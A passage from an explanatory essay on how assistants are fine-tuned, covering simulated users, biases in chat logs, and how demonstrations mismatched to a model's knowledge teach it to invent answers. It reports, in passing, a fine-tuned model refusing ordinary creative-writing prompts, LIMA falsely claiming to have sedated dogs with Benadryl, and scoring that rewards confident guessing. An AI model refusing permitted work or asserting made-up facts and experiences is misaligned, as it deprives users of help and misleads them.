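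Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the assistant and solve coding and maths problems for both kinds of simulated user. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when the trained simulator did. They consider the lower score more realistic. But the trained simulator passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added its own requirements, such as naming a function "rabbit". Some of the failures may therefore have come from missing information or from requirements that conflicted with the original task. Real users also leave out information and add requirements, but the experiment didn't include any, so we can't tell from it how often they do.

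*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares people with simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, using the same GPT-5.5 agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading assistant models played the customer. With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate was within about 10 points of its rate with people. The paper calls the people real users, but τ-bench's customers and orders are fictional, so they were presumably working through assigned tasks, like the recruits who called Pittsburgh's bus line. Even so, the gap of about 20 points is strong evidence that role-playing models make an agent's job too easy.

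Detailed instructions can help a model play the user. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 online workers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, getting help with either a maths problem or writing a document. GPT-4o playing the user was wordier and more polite than the workers. When the researchers gave it a detailed profile of each worker, including message length and what the worker already knew, ratings of the assistants based on its conversations agreed more closely with the workers' own ratings. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

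However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was trying to match. If a profile records that a worker struggled with a concept, it reveals part of how the session went. The correlations may be lower for people whose conversations the simulator's designers haven't already seen.

### Does the difference change the trained assistant?

Some early evidence suggests that the choice of requests matters. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two collections of research datasets rewritten as instructions, and compared both versions with its own supervised model on customers' requests. The T0 version won 26.8% of the comparisons and the FLAN version 29.8%. But the answers in those collections also differed from what OpenAI's labellers wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requests.

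Suh and colleagues published a much better controlled experiment in May 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, in conversations of up to five exchanges. Only the simulated user differed between the copies, and all the simulators were versions of one larger Qwen2.5 model. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10. These two models were given a summary of what the user wanted, while the assistant had to work it out from the conversation.

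There were four simulators. The simplest role-played the user from the first message. The second began with a real first message from WildChat and role-played the rest, and the third did the same with varied personalities, such as an impatient user. The fourth was trained on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations and also began with a real first message.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real WildChat conversations kept out of the training data. Each assistant wrote the last reply, and other language models judged it against a checklist for that conversation. The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to compare three of the assistants.

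| Simulated user in training | Wins against the starting assistant, WildBench | Wins against the starting assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real first message, then role-play | 59.9% | not tested |
| Real first message, then role-play with varied personalities | 61.3% | not tested |
| Real first message, then the simulator that learned from users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

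In the human study, each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on a subject chosen from a list. Two anonymous assistants replied side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the starting assistant in 58.1% of comparisons (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and to the one trained with pure role-play in 57.3% (53.4% to 61.1%). Training with pure role-play brought no detectable improvement over the starting assistant (50.6%, 46.5% to 54.9%).

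The judge models had scored the assistant much higher after the same training. Its average rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator as its partner, and from 60.9 to 72.9 with the learned simulator, which it hadn't trained with. People still didn't prefer it, so higher scores from model judges in simulated conversations can be a poor guide to what people prefer.

The learned simulator has a real but modest effect, since people still chose the other assistant in roughly two out of five comparisons. The human comparison also changes both the opening request and the simulated user's later messages, because the pure role-player invented its opening request while the learned simulator used a real one. The WildBench results help separate these two changes. Training with real first messages followed by role-play beat training with role-play throughout in 55.2% of comparisons.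 Replacing the remaining role-play with the learned simulator then beat that version in 60.0%. Realistic opening requests therefore seem to help somewhat, and realistic reactions to the assistant's replies probably help more.

The improvement was mainly in open-ended work. Compared with pure role-play, training with the learned simulator raised the share of checklist items satisfied by 12.9 percentage points for creative writing and 10.2 for editing, but made no significant difference for maths or coding. This makes sense because the quality of a story, unlike the answer to a sum, depends on what the reader wanted. Using a larger model for the learned simulator also produced a better assistant, but using a larger model for role-play made no significant difference.

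This evidence has several limitations. The assistant was tiny by current standards, and everything was in English. WildBench comes from the same website as the learned simulator's training data, which favours that simulator. The human study doesn't have this problem, but its participants were recruited and chose from a list. Most importantly for labellers, the invented requests came from a language model, Qwen, playing a role. Requests made up by people are probably more varied, so replacing them with real ones might bring a smaller gain. The experiment also used reinforcement learning, and the effect could be different for a model that learns by copying written answers.

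Phan and colleagues report a similar pattern at a larger scale. They trained one version of an agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with their own simulator, then tested both on eight kinds of task with nine other simulated users. The version trained with their simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. But no people took part in this test, and Suh and colleagues' role-play result is a good reason to test with people before believing that users would notice the difference.

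### Logs mislead too

The comparisons so far have treated the logs as the standard for what users ask, which gives the logs too much credit. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M show what visitors typed into free research websites in particular months. Zhao and colleagues warn that most of WildChat's users were probably connected with IT, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. The table above supports the second point. ShareGPT and WildChat both record conversations with OpenAI's models, but the share of flagged user turns is nearly 40 times as high in WildChat. ShareGPT contains only conversations that people were happy for others to see. Neither figure is a good estimate for ChatGPT's users in general.

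Many visitors also came only to try out the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues encouraged this by publishing rankings of the models and turning comparison into a game. A person who asks a riddle to see which of two models gets it right is much like a labeller, because they already know the answer.

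Zheng and colleagues found that some user requests came in near-identical groups, which someone had probably submitted with a script. According to *WildVis* (2024), WildChat has a distinct cluster of requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator. Before training their simulator, Suh and colleagues removed every English conversation whose opening message contained a run of seven words that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. This cut WildChat by 36%, and the new material in a later, larger release by 76%. The filter must have caught some ordinary phrases too, but these are large proportions for data valued mainly for being natural.

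*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the later release's collection period. Its data cleaning removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 IP addresses, an average of more than 200 per address.

Cleaning a log can also make it less realistic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) leaves out WildChat conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, were explicit, or were too ambiguous to classify. That is reasonable for a study of how conversations go wrong in less obvious ways, but a developer who applied the same filters to training data would lose many of the vague and awkward requests that labellers don't invent.

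Companies' own figures avoid some of these problems, but they vary widely between products. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that only 4.2% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts concerned programming. In the same month, Anthropic's Economic Index put computing and mathematical tasks at 36% of use of its assistant, Claude. The categories aren't identical, but a difference this large must mostly reflect who uses each product and for what. If either company trained its assistant on requests sent to the other's, it would get the proportions badly wrong.

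Requests also change over time. InstructGPT's customers asked for new text about seven times as often as for rewriting. By 2025, about two thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT study asked the model to edit, translate or criticise text the user supplied. The mix of tasks that *No Robots* took from InstructGPT is therefore out of date.

The hardest problem is that people ask for what they think a system can do, as the InstructGPT paper's illustrative requests show. Someone using InstructGPT asks it to summarise a passage for a second-grade student. Someone who needs the same thing from the older GPT-3 writes a story in which a child asks a parent what the passage means, and stops just before the parent's plain-language explanation. A developer who treated the GPT-3 log as evidence of what users need would wrongly conclude that they wanted help finishing stories.

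The user with the web page at least asked the model to make the PDF. Others must have assumed it couldn't and never asked, so their needs don't appear in the log.

Phan and colleagues point out that logs also omit why people say what they say, so they used ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which users explain why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. These reports reveal habits that are hard to see in a transcript, such as judging answers by a standard the user never mentions. People don't always know why they did something, and being asked may change how they behave. But without self-reports, it's often impossible to tell from a log whether the last answer was any good, because users stop typing both when they give up and when they have what they came for.

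## What does a model learn from a writer who knows different things?

Even when a request comes from a real user, the person who writes the answer knows different things from the model that will copy it. In a talk at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued that this mismatch is one cause of *hallucination*, the usual name for a model's plausible but false statements. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* is a recording of the talk.

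### Schulman's argument

In The Decoder's account of the talk, Schulman describes a pretrained model as holding a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it what to do with them. If a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "sci-fi", a model that already has this fact learns to state it. But suppose a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model never picked up the answer, *Solo*. The demonstration is correct, but it trains the model to produce a title it has no basis for. Conversely, if the writer gives a wrong answer or admits to not knowing when the model has the right answer, the model learns to withhold it.

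A conscientious writer can't avoid this, because they can't see which facts the model has.

Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated the argument and asked what happens when a model trains on an answer it hasn't already learned. It may memorise only that answer, which is harmless but not much use, since an assistant has to answer questions outside the dataset. Or it may generalise to other questions whose answers it hasn't learned, and so learn to make things up. Goldberg limits the argument to requests that depend on the model's own knowledge, which excludes summarising a text the user supplies or writing a story.

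Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had made a more general version of the point two years earlier. Let $h$ stand for whatever the writer knows and the model doesn't. The closest the model can get to the writer's behaviour is an average over the possibilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, h)$$

Writing an answer $y$ according to this formula is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and then answering as confidently as a writer who had observed that value. The answer doesn't show that $h$ was guessed. Gao's version also covers skills. If a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, a model that copies them will use one just as rarely, even if it is bad at mental arithmetic.

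### A hundred questions

Suppose a writer can answer 80 of 100 factual questions and says they don't know the other 20. The model knows the answers to 60, meaning it reliably gives them when asked, and the writer can also answer 50 of those.

| | Writer can answer | Writer can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows | 50, trained to answer | 10, trained to decline |
| Model doesn't know | 30, trained to answer | 10, trained to decline |

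Even if the model could always tell whether it knows the answer to a question, it would still be trained to answer 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't know and to decline 10 of the 60 it does.

The loss is lowest when the model behaves as the writer did, and this shapes how it handles new questions. If the model can go only on whether it knows the answer itself, it imitates the writer best by answering 83% of the questions it knows (50 out of 60) and 75% of those it doesn't (30 out of 40). On another 100 questions like these, it would give 50 answers it knows and 30 guesses, whereas all 80 of the writer's answers were correct. An assistant that answered only what it knew would answer 60 and decline 40.

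A better-informed writer leads the model to guess more. If the writer looks everything up and answers all 100 questions, those answers train the model to guess on the 40 it doesn't know. A better-informed model has mostly the opposite problem. If a later model knows 95 of the answers, including 77 that the original writer can give, the writer's data trains it to guess on only 3 questions but to decline 18 that it could have answered. Gao considers this problem generally less dangerous, though it could mislead developers about what a model can do.

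In one respect, the example makes real datasets look better than they are, because its writer says "I don't know" 20 times. Real writers can often skip a question instead. Dolly's writers, for instance, chose colleagues' questions that they expected to answer correctly. If the writer in the example skips the 20 hard questions, the data contains 80 answers and no examples of declining.

Models trained on such data do seem to answer nearly everything. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 3,468 English answers from OpenAssistant and asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined four times, and Wikipedia supported only 36% of the claims in the biographies it wrote.

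### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of Schulman's idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To test the model's knowledge, they asked each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

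They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions that weren't in any of the sets. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, a model trained with the unknown facts was almost as accurate as one trained with them removed.

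The harm came with longer training. With half the facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. With only unknown facts, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the original model had always got right.

A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples in the set are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers the predicted score by about 4.2 points, which matches the measured drop.

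Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training, though the coefficient on $U$ was smaller, at −3.0. Learning unfamiliar locations made the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers not based on its existing knowledge.

That may be right, but the experiment tests Schulman's argument less directly than it appears to. Schulman predicts that the model will guess more about things it doesn't know. The experiment instead measures how much the model loses of what it did know, in a setting where it normally answered every question. A model could lose known facts because it has learned to guess, or because learning the new facts interfered with what it already knew.

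### Guessing or forgetting?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in open models. Accuracy on a set of facts the model already knew, which were kept out of training, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned facts it hadn't known. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only facts the model already knew.

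Next they taught a model made-up places and the countries they were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Training on a million name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while training on a million coded places lowered it by at most 4. If the harm came from learning to assert things without a basis, the coded places should have been about as harmful, since the model knew nothing about either kind. With 10,000 places, the loss shrank as more code was mixed into the names, from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and, for pure codes, 2.1.

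Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that looks up each answer by a key, which is the model's internal representation of the subject. Training on a new fact about Bergadena changes the stored answer for Milan in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. Bergadena's key is close to those of real cities, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. A random code's key overlaps little with any other, so learning a fact about the code has little effect on other answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

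This kind of forgetting is largely preventable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, which cut the drop from 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Forgetting also seems fairly small in ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca had 79.5% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 82.0% before any fine-tuning.

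So interference is probably the main reason that fine-tuning a model on new facts damages its knowledge of old ones. This doesn't refute Schulman, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before fine-tuning. They didn't test whether teaching the model a million coded places made it more likely to invent things about subjects it had never known.

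Two other studies come closer to testing that. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Schulman's argument predicts this result, which suggests that changing those answers to "I don't know" would change how the model responds to unfamiliar questions.

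Becker and colleagues split the OpenAssistant answers into individual claims and estimated which ones Qwen3-4B knew. They then made three versions of the data, each with the same requests and with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions were meant to differ only in the share of known claims in their answers.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
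|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

This is the best evidence for Schulman's argument. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose training answers stuck to what it knew learned to decline often. The other two were trained on refusals alongside confident answers they had no basis for, so whether they knew something was a poor guide to what the writer would do, as in the example of the 100 questions. The test is limited because it used one small model, and because answers with a smaller share of known claims also made fewer claims overall, averaging 12.6 at 0% and 16.5 at 100%. Going from 50% to 0% also made oddly little difference.

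### False answers that no writer taught

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to causes that don't require the writer and the model to know different things. They show that pretraining would lead a model to make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Their proof uses a language model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates false statements is roughly at least twice this classifier's error rate. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier can't do well on people who rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

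This holds for models that are *calibrated*, meaning roughly that their probabilities match how often things are true. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it minimises the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning. A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but the text it learns from isn't written that way.

Kalai and colleagues then ask why later training doesn't remove these errors, and blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can then only help. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

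$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so it pays to answer only above the stated level of confidence.

Suppose the model that can answer 60 of the 100 questions guesses on the other 40 and gets 5% of them right. Under ordinary marking, guessing raises its score from 60 to 62. With $t = 0.9$, each wrong answer subtracts nine points, so guessing lowers its score from 60 to −280.

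If Kalai and colleagues are right about pretraining, the model would already make things up before it saw any demonstrations, even if the writers knew exactly what it knew. But their bound applies only to calibrated models, and they stress that later training could produce a model that answers what it knows and declines the rest. Demonstrations are one chance to teach that, and mismatched demonstrations waste it, so the two accounts are compatible. Kalai and colleagues' point about tests is plausible but less well supported, because they argue from incentives and don't train models under both kinds of marking to measure the difference.

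### Claims that are false of a machine

Writers also differ from the model in their circumstances. They have bodies, memories and jobs, which they mention without thinking. A person who writes that a film made them cry may be telling the truth, but the same sentence is false when an assistant produces it.

*Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) measured how common such lines are. The researchers took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and asked online workers whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. Some workers imagined a humanoid robot and others a chatbot, but this made only a small difference to their answers.

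- In MultiWOZ, where the wizard was booking hotels and trains, the workers judged almost every reply possible for a machine.
- In Wizard of Wikipedia, where the wizard discussed a topic with an encyclopedia article to hand, they judged about 14% impossible.
- In Multi-Session Chat, where paid workers got to know each other while playing assigned characters, they judged about 30% impossible.

The problem therefore depends on what the writer was doing. Someone looking up trains has little reason to mention a daughter's favourite pizza.

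Models reproduce these claims. The workers judged about a third of the replies from Blender, a chatbot trained on a similar mixture of conversations, to be impossible. Telling a model that it is a machine doesn't fully solve this. GPT-3, with a prompt describing it as an AI assistant, gave impossible replies to about 17% of a set of fairly provocative messages (90% interval 8% to 25%). Models of around a billion parameters did no worse than the largest.

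These percentages are rough. Gros and colleagues had to discard more than half of the survey responses because of poor quality, and the ratings are opinions about what machines can do. Those opinions can also become outdated as assistants gain new abilities. An assistant that couldn't truthfully offer to check the weather in 2022 can do so once it has web search, although software updates are unlikely to make it able to cry at a film.

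Gros and colleagues advise telling wizards clearly that they are playing a machine. Writers can avoid this mismatch more easily than the one Schulman describes, because they can see that "my daughter" is wrong for any assistant without testing what a particular model knows.

### Checking what the model knows first

The obvious reply to Schulman is to find out what the model knows before choosing its training answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They took the training set in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Accuracy on the questions it answered also no longer fell with longer training.

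Out of 100 questions, the original model gave 43 right answers and 57 wrong ones. The relabelled model gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and declined 41. It gave 35 fewer wrong answers but also 7 fewer right ones, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes.

Meta used the idea in Llama 3, a large commercial model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey et al., 2024) says this stage of training should make a model "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. The researchers took passages from the pretraining text and had Llama 3 write factual questions about them. The model then answered each question several times without seeing the passage, and Llama 3 judged the answers against it. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as a training example, so no human writer had to guess what the model knew.

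Long answers are harder to filter because they can mix facts the model can recall with facts it can't. Becker and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to write five questions about each factual claim in the OpenAssistant answers. The model they were going to train then answered each question twice. They kept a claim if the answers to at least two questions confirmed it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answer without the other claims, or wrote a refusal if too little was left. Qwen3-4B could reliably recall 79.4% of the factual claims that OpenAssistant's volunteers had made, so training it on the unfiltered answers meant training it to assert the other fifth or so as well.

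The next table gives results for the 500 biographies. It includes OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. The last column is calculated from the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Model and training | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answers as written | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, answers rewritten after probing | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
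| OLMo 3 7B, answers as written | 3 | 5,347 | about 9,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B, answers rewritten after probing | 120 | 3,730 | about 4,200 |
| OLMo 3 7B, developers' own supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after the developers' later stages | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 |

Rewriting the answers removed more than three quarters of Qwen's unsupported claims, but also half of its supported ones. Becker and colleagues report a larger improvement on a measure that counts every refusal as a perfect answer, which inflates the score of a model that refuses half the time. The refusals were mostly sensible, since nearly all concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. But the model also became too cautious elsewhere, refusing 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those were for creative writing, which hardly depends on knowing facts.

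Training the model on its own answers is cheaper, but it didn't help. A pretrained model also makes things up, so its answers don't contain only what it knows, as they would in principle, and training on them teaches it to keep making things up.

Probing produces training data that fits only the model that was probed. A model that can answer more questions needs a new set of answers, or it will learn to decline questions it could have answered. Probing also doesn't filter out claims that are false when a machine makes them about itself. Becker and colleagues' procedure automatically keeps anything subjective, so it would presumably keep a remark about crying at a film.

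When the writer looked something up, a developer can sometimes include the source in the request. The demonstration then teaches the model to use a source, which Goldberg considers safe. Schulman also recommended letting assistants search for and cite sources, so that they have sources to work from when people use them. Gao doubts that developers can ever supply everything a writer relied on, and if they miss something, the model guesses without any sign that it is guessing.

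### Scoring answers instead of writing them

Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning. He thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty or question a premise, but not when, because that depends on what the model knows. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each, so nobody has to work out in advance what it knows. Guesses are wrong more often than known answers, so a model that guesses too much loses points. Goldberg suggests a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. He adds that the model first needs some demonstrations of "I don't know", since it can't earn points for an answer it never gives.

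The OLMo 3 results fit this fairly well. The stages after supervised fine-tuning cut unsupported claims in biographies by more than half without reducing the number of supported ones, a better result than probing achieved with the same base model. Most of the new refusals appeared during preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, before reinforcement learning began. On a second test, with prompts about 500 people, places and other subjects, the later stages raised the share of supported claims only from 77.9% to 78.5%, while probing raised it from 77.9% to 82.7%. The comparison isn't controlled, because OLMo's developers used different and much more extensive training data.

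Reinforcement learning can also make things worse if the scores are bad. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Schulman pointed out that the scoring model behind ChatGPT learned only which of two answers people preferred, not how much worse a false one was. The people comparing the answers often couldn't check them and might choose whichever sounded more convincing.

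The scoring model can also have gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that its mistakes about unfamiliar facts can seriously undermine reinforcement learning meant to make a model more factual. They got better results on biographies and plot summaries by controlling how the scoring model errs on unfamiliar material. This method builds on their finding that unfamiliar training examples shape a model's mistakes.

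## Are human-written answers good enough to copy?

Even if a writer knew exactly what the model knows, their answers might not be worth copying, because the model might be able to write better ones. Few developers had to worry about this in 2022, because people wrote much better answers than language models did, and copying those answers worked very well.

### What copying people achieved

In the best-known result, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare models' answers to customers' requests. The labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This comparison overstates the effect of demonstrations, though, because the InstructGPT model had also learned from labellers' rankings of answers.

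The full-size models show more clearly what each stage contributed. GPT-3 did worst on its own. It did better with an introductory text before each request, chosen through a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. A version trained only to copy demonstrations did better still. The final model, which had also learned from rankings, beat that version about 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models weren't preferred just because they matched the tastes of the people who trained them.

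In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well an assistant could perform when fine-tuned only on demonstrations. They used 1,000 demonstrations to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 requests. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples.

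This was a strong result for human writing, but only a limited one for people playing the assistant. The researchers wrote just 200 of the 1,000 answers in that role. Another 750 came from public websites:

- 400 were highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.
- 200 were wikiHow articles.
- 150 were stories and poems that Reddit users had written from prompts.

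The last 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. So most of the answers were by people writing as themselves, for readers who might use or enjoy the result. The researchers picked the best of this writing and made it sound more like an assistant's. For example, they dropped Stack Exchange answers containing "I" or "my", and changed "This article" at the start of wikiHow pages to "The following answer".

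That didn't remove every trace of a human writer. When a user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." This is bad advice, and no machine can truthfully claim to have done it.

The test also favoured LIMA somewhat. A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test requests, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had talked enough to share assumptions. The crowd workers had to imagine they had asked the questions. The researchers also looked more closely at 50 answers, rating half excellent and finding six that did not fulfil the request.

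### Does fine-tuning teach anything new?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use when responding to users. If so, a developer needs only a small number of excellent examples, and can afford to have very good writers produce them.

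Their experiments on a smaller model fit this fairly well. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the model's answers. Filtering 2,000 examples for quality and style raised the answers' average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways.

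The effect of 30 extra conversations was more striking. LIMA had no conversations in its original training data, and it failed in 15 of 42 replies when the researchers chatted with it. After training on the 30 conversations as well, it failed in one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model what a conversation is, so it had presumably learned that in pretraining. (The researchers held only ten test chats with each version.)

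Later work has challenged the hypothesis. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge and coding showed little improvement unless the training data closely matched the test. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes style, but it also means that crowd workers, whose ratings were LIMA's main evidence, can miss large differences in ability.

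In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned several models on increasing numbers of examples and measured whether the answers were correct. Scores in areas such as maths and coding kept rising as they added examples, long after a handful had been enough to set the style. LIMA's scores levelled off, but they were ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, which may have missed this kind of improvement. The hypothesis therefore seems about right for tone and layout but wrong for skills that a model can still improve with more training. For those skills the quality of the examples matters a lot, so a developer should want the best available answers, whether people or models wrote them.

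### How models passed their examples

By 2008, Rieser and Lemon's music player had outperformed a version trained to copy the wizards, the people who had played its part. Language models likewise outperformed versions trained only to copy human writing once developers also trained them on people's preferences.

In InstructGPT's case, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs in which one answer is better than the other. Ouyang and colleagues trained a scoring model to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a number, $r(x, y)$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a labeller will prefer:

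$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to write answers with high scores. This procedure does not guarantee that a human-written answer scores highest. The researchers set the zero point so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average, so the scoring model rated any answer with a positive score above the average demonstration.

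*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the clearest early example of a model outperforming the human answers it was trained on. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries that people had added to their own posts as examples. Judges preferred the summaries of a large model trained only to imitate these examples to the originals 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of the size that had also learned from human preferences, the figure was 61%. The originals were easy to beat because people had written them quickly for a forum. The researchers said they couldn't afford to collect as many high-quality human summaries for comparison, so their result doesn't show that training on preferences beats training on excellent demonstrations.

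WebGPT, another OpenAI project, made a fairer comparison in 2021. People answered questions from a Reddit forum using a text-only web browser, and GPT-3 learned to use the same browser by copying them. The final system wrote 64 answers to each question and picked the one its scoring model rated highest. Judges preferred this answer to the human demonstrator's 56% of the time. The model and the demonstrators had the same tools and sources, as Levin and Passonneau had wanted for wizards and machines, so the model's small lead is hard to attribute to better information.

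In 2023 Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 after 27,540. It had checked 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those written by annotators, so it spent more of its money on having annotators compare answers. The annotators' writing varied a lot, but they agreed more about which of two answers was better.

### Doctors' answers and models' answers

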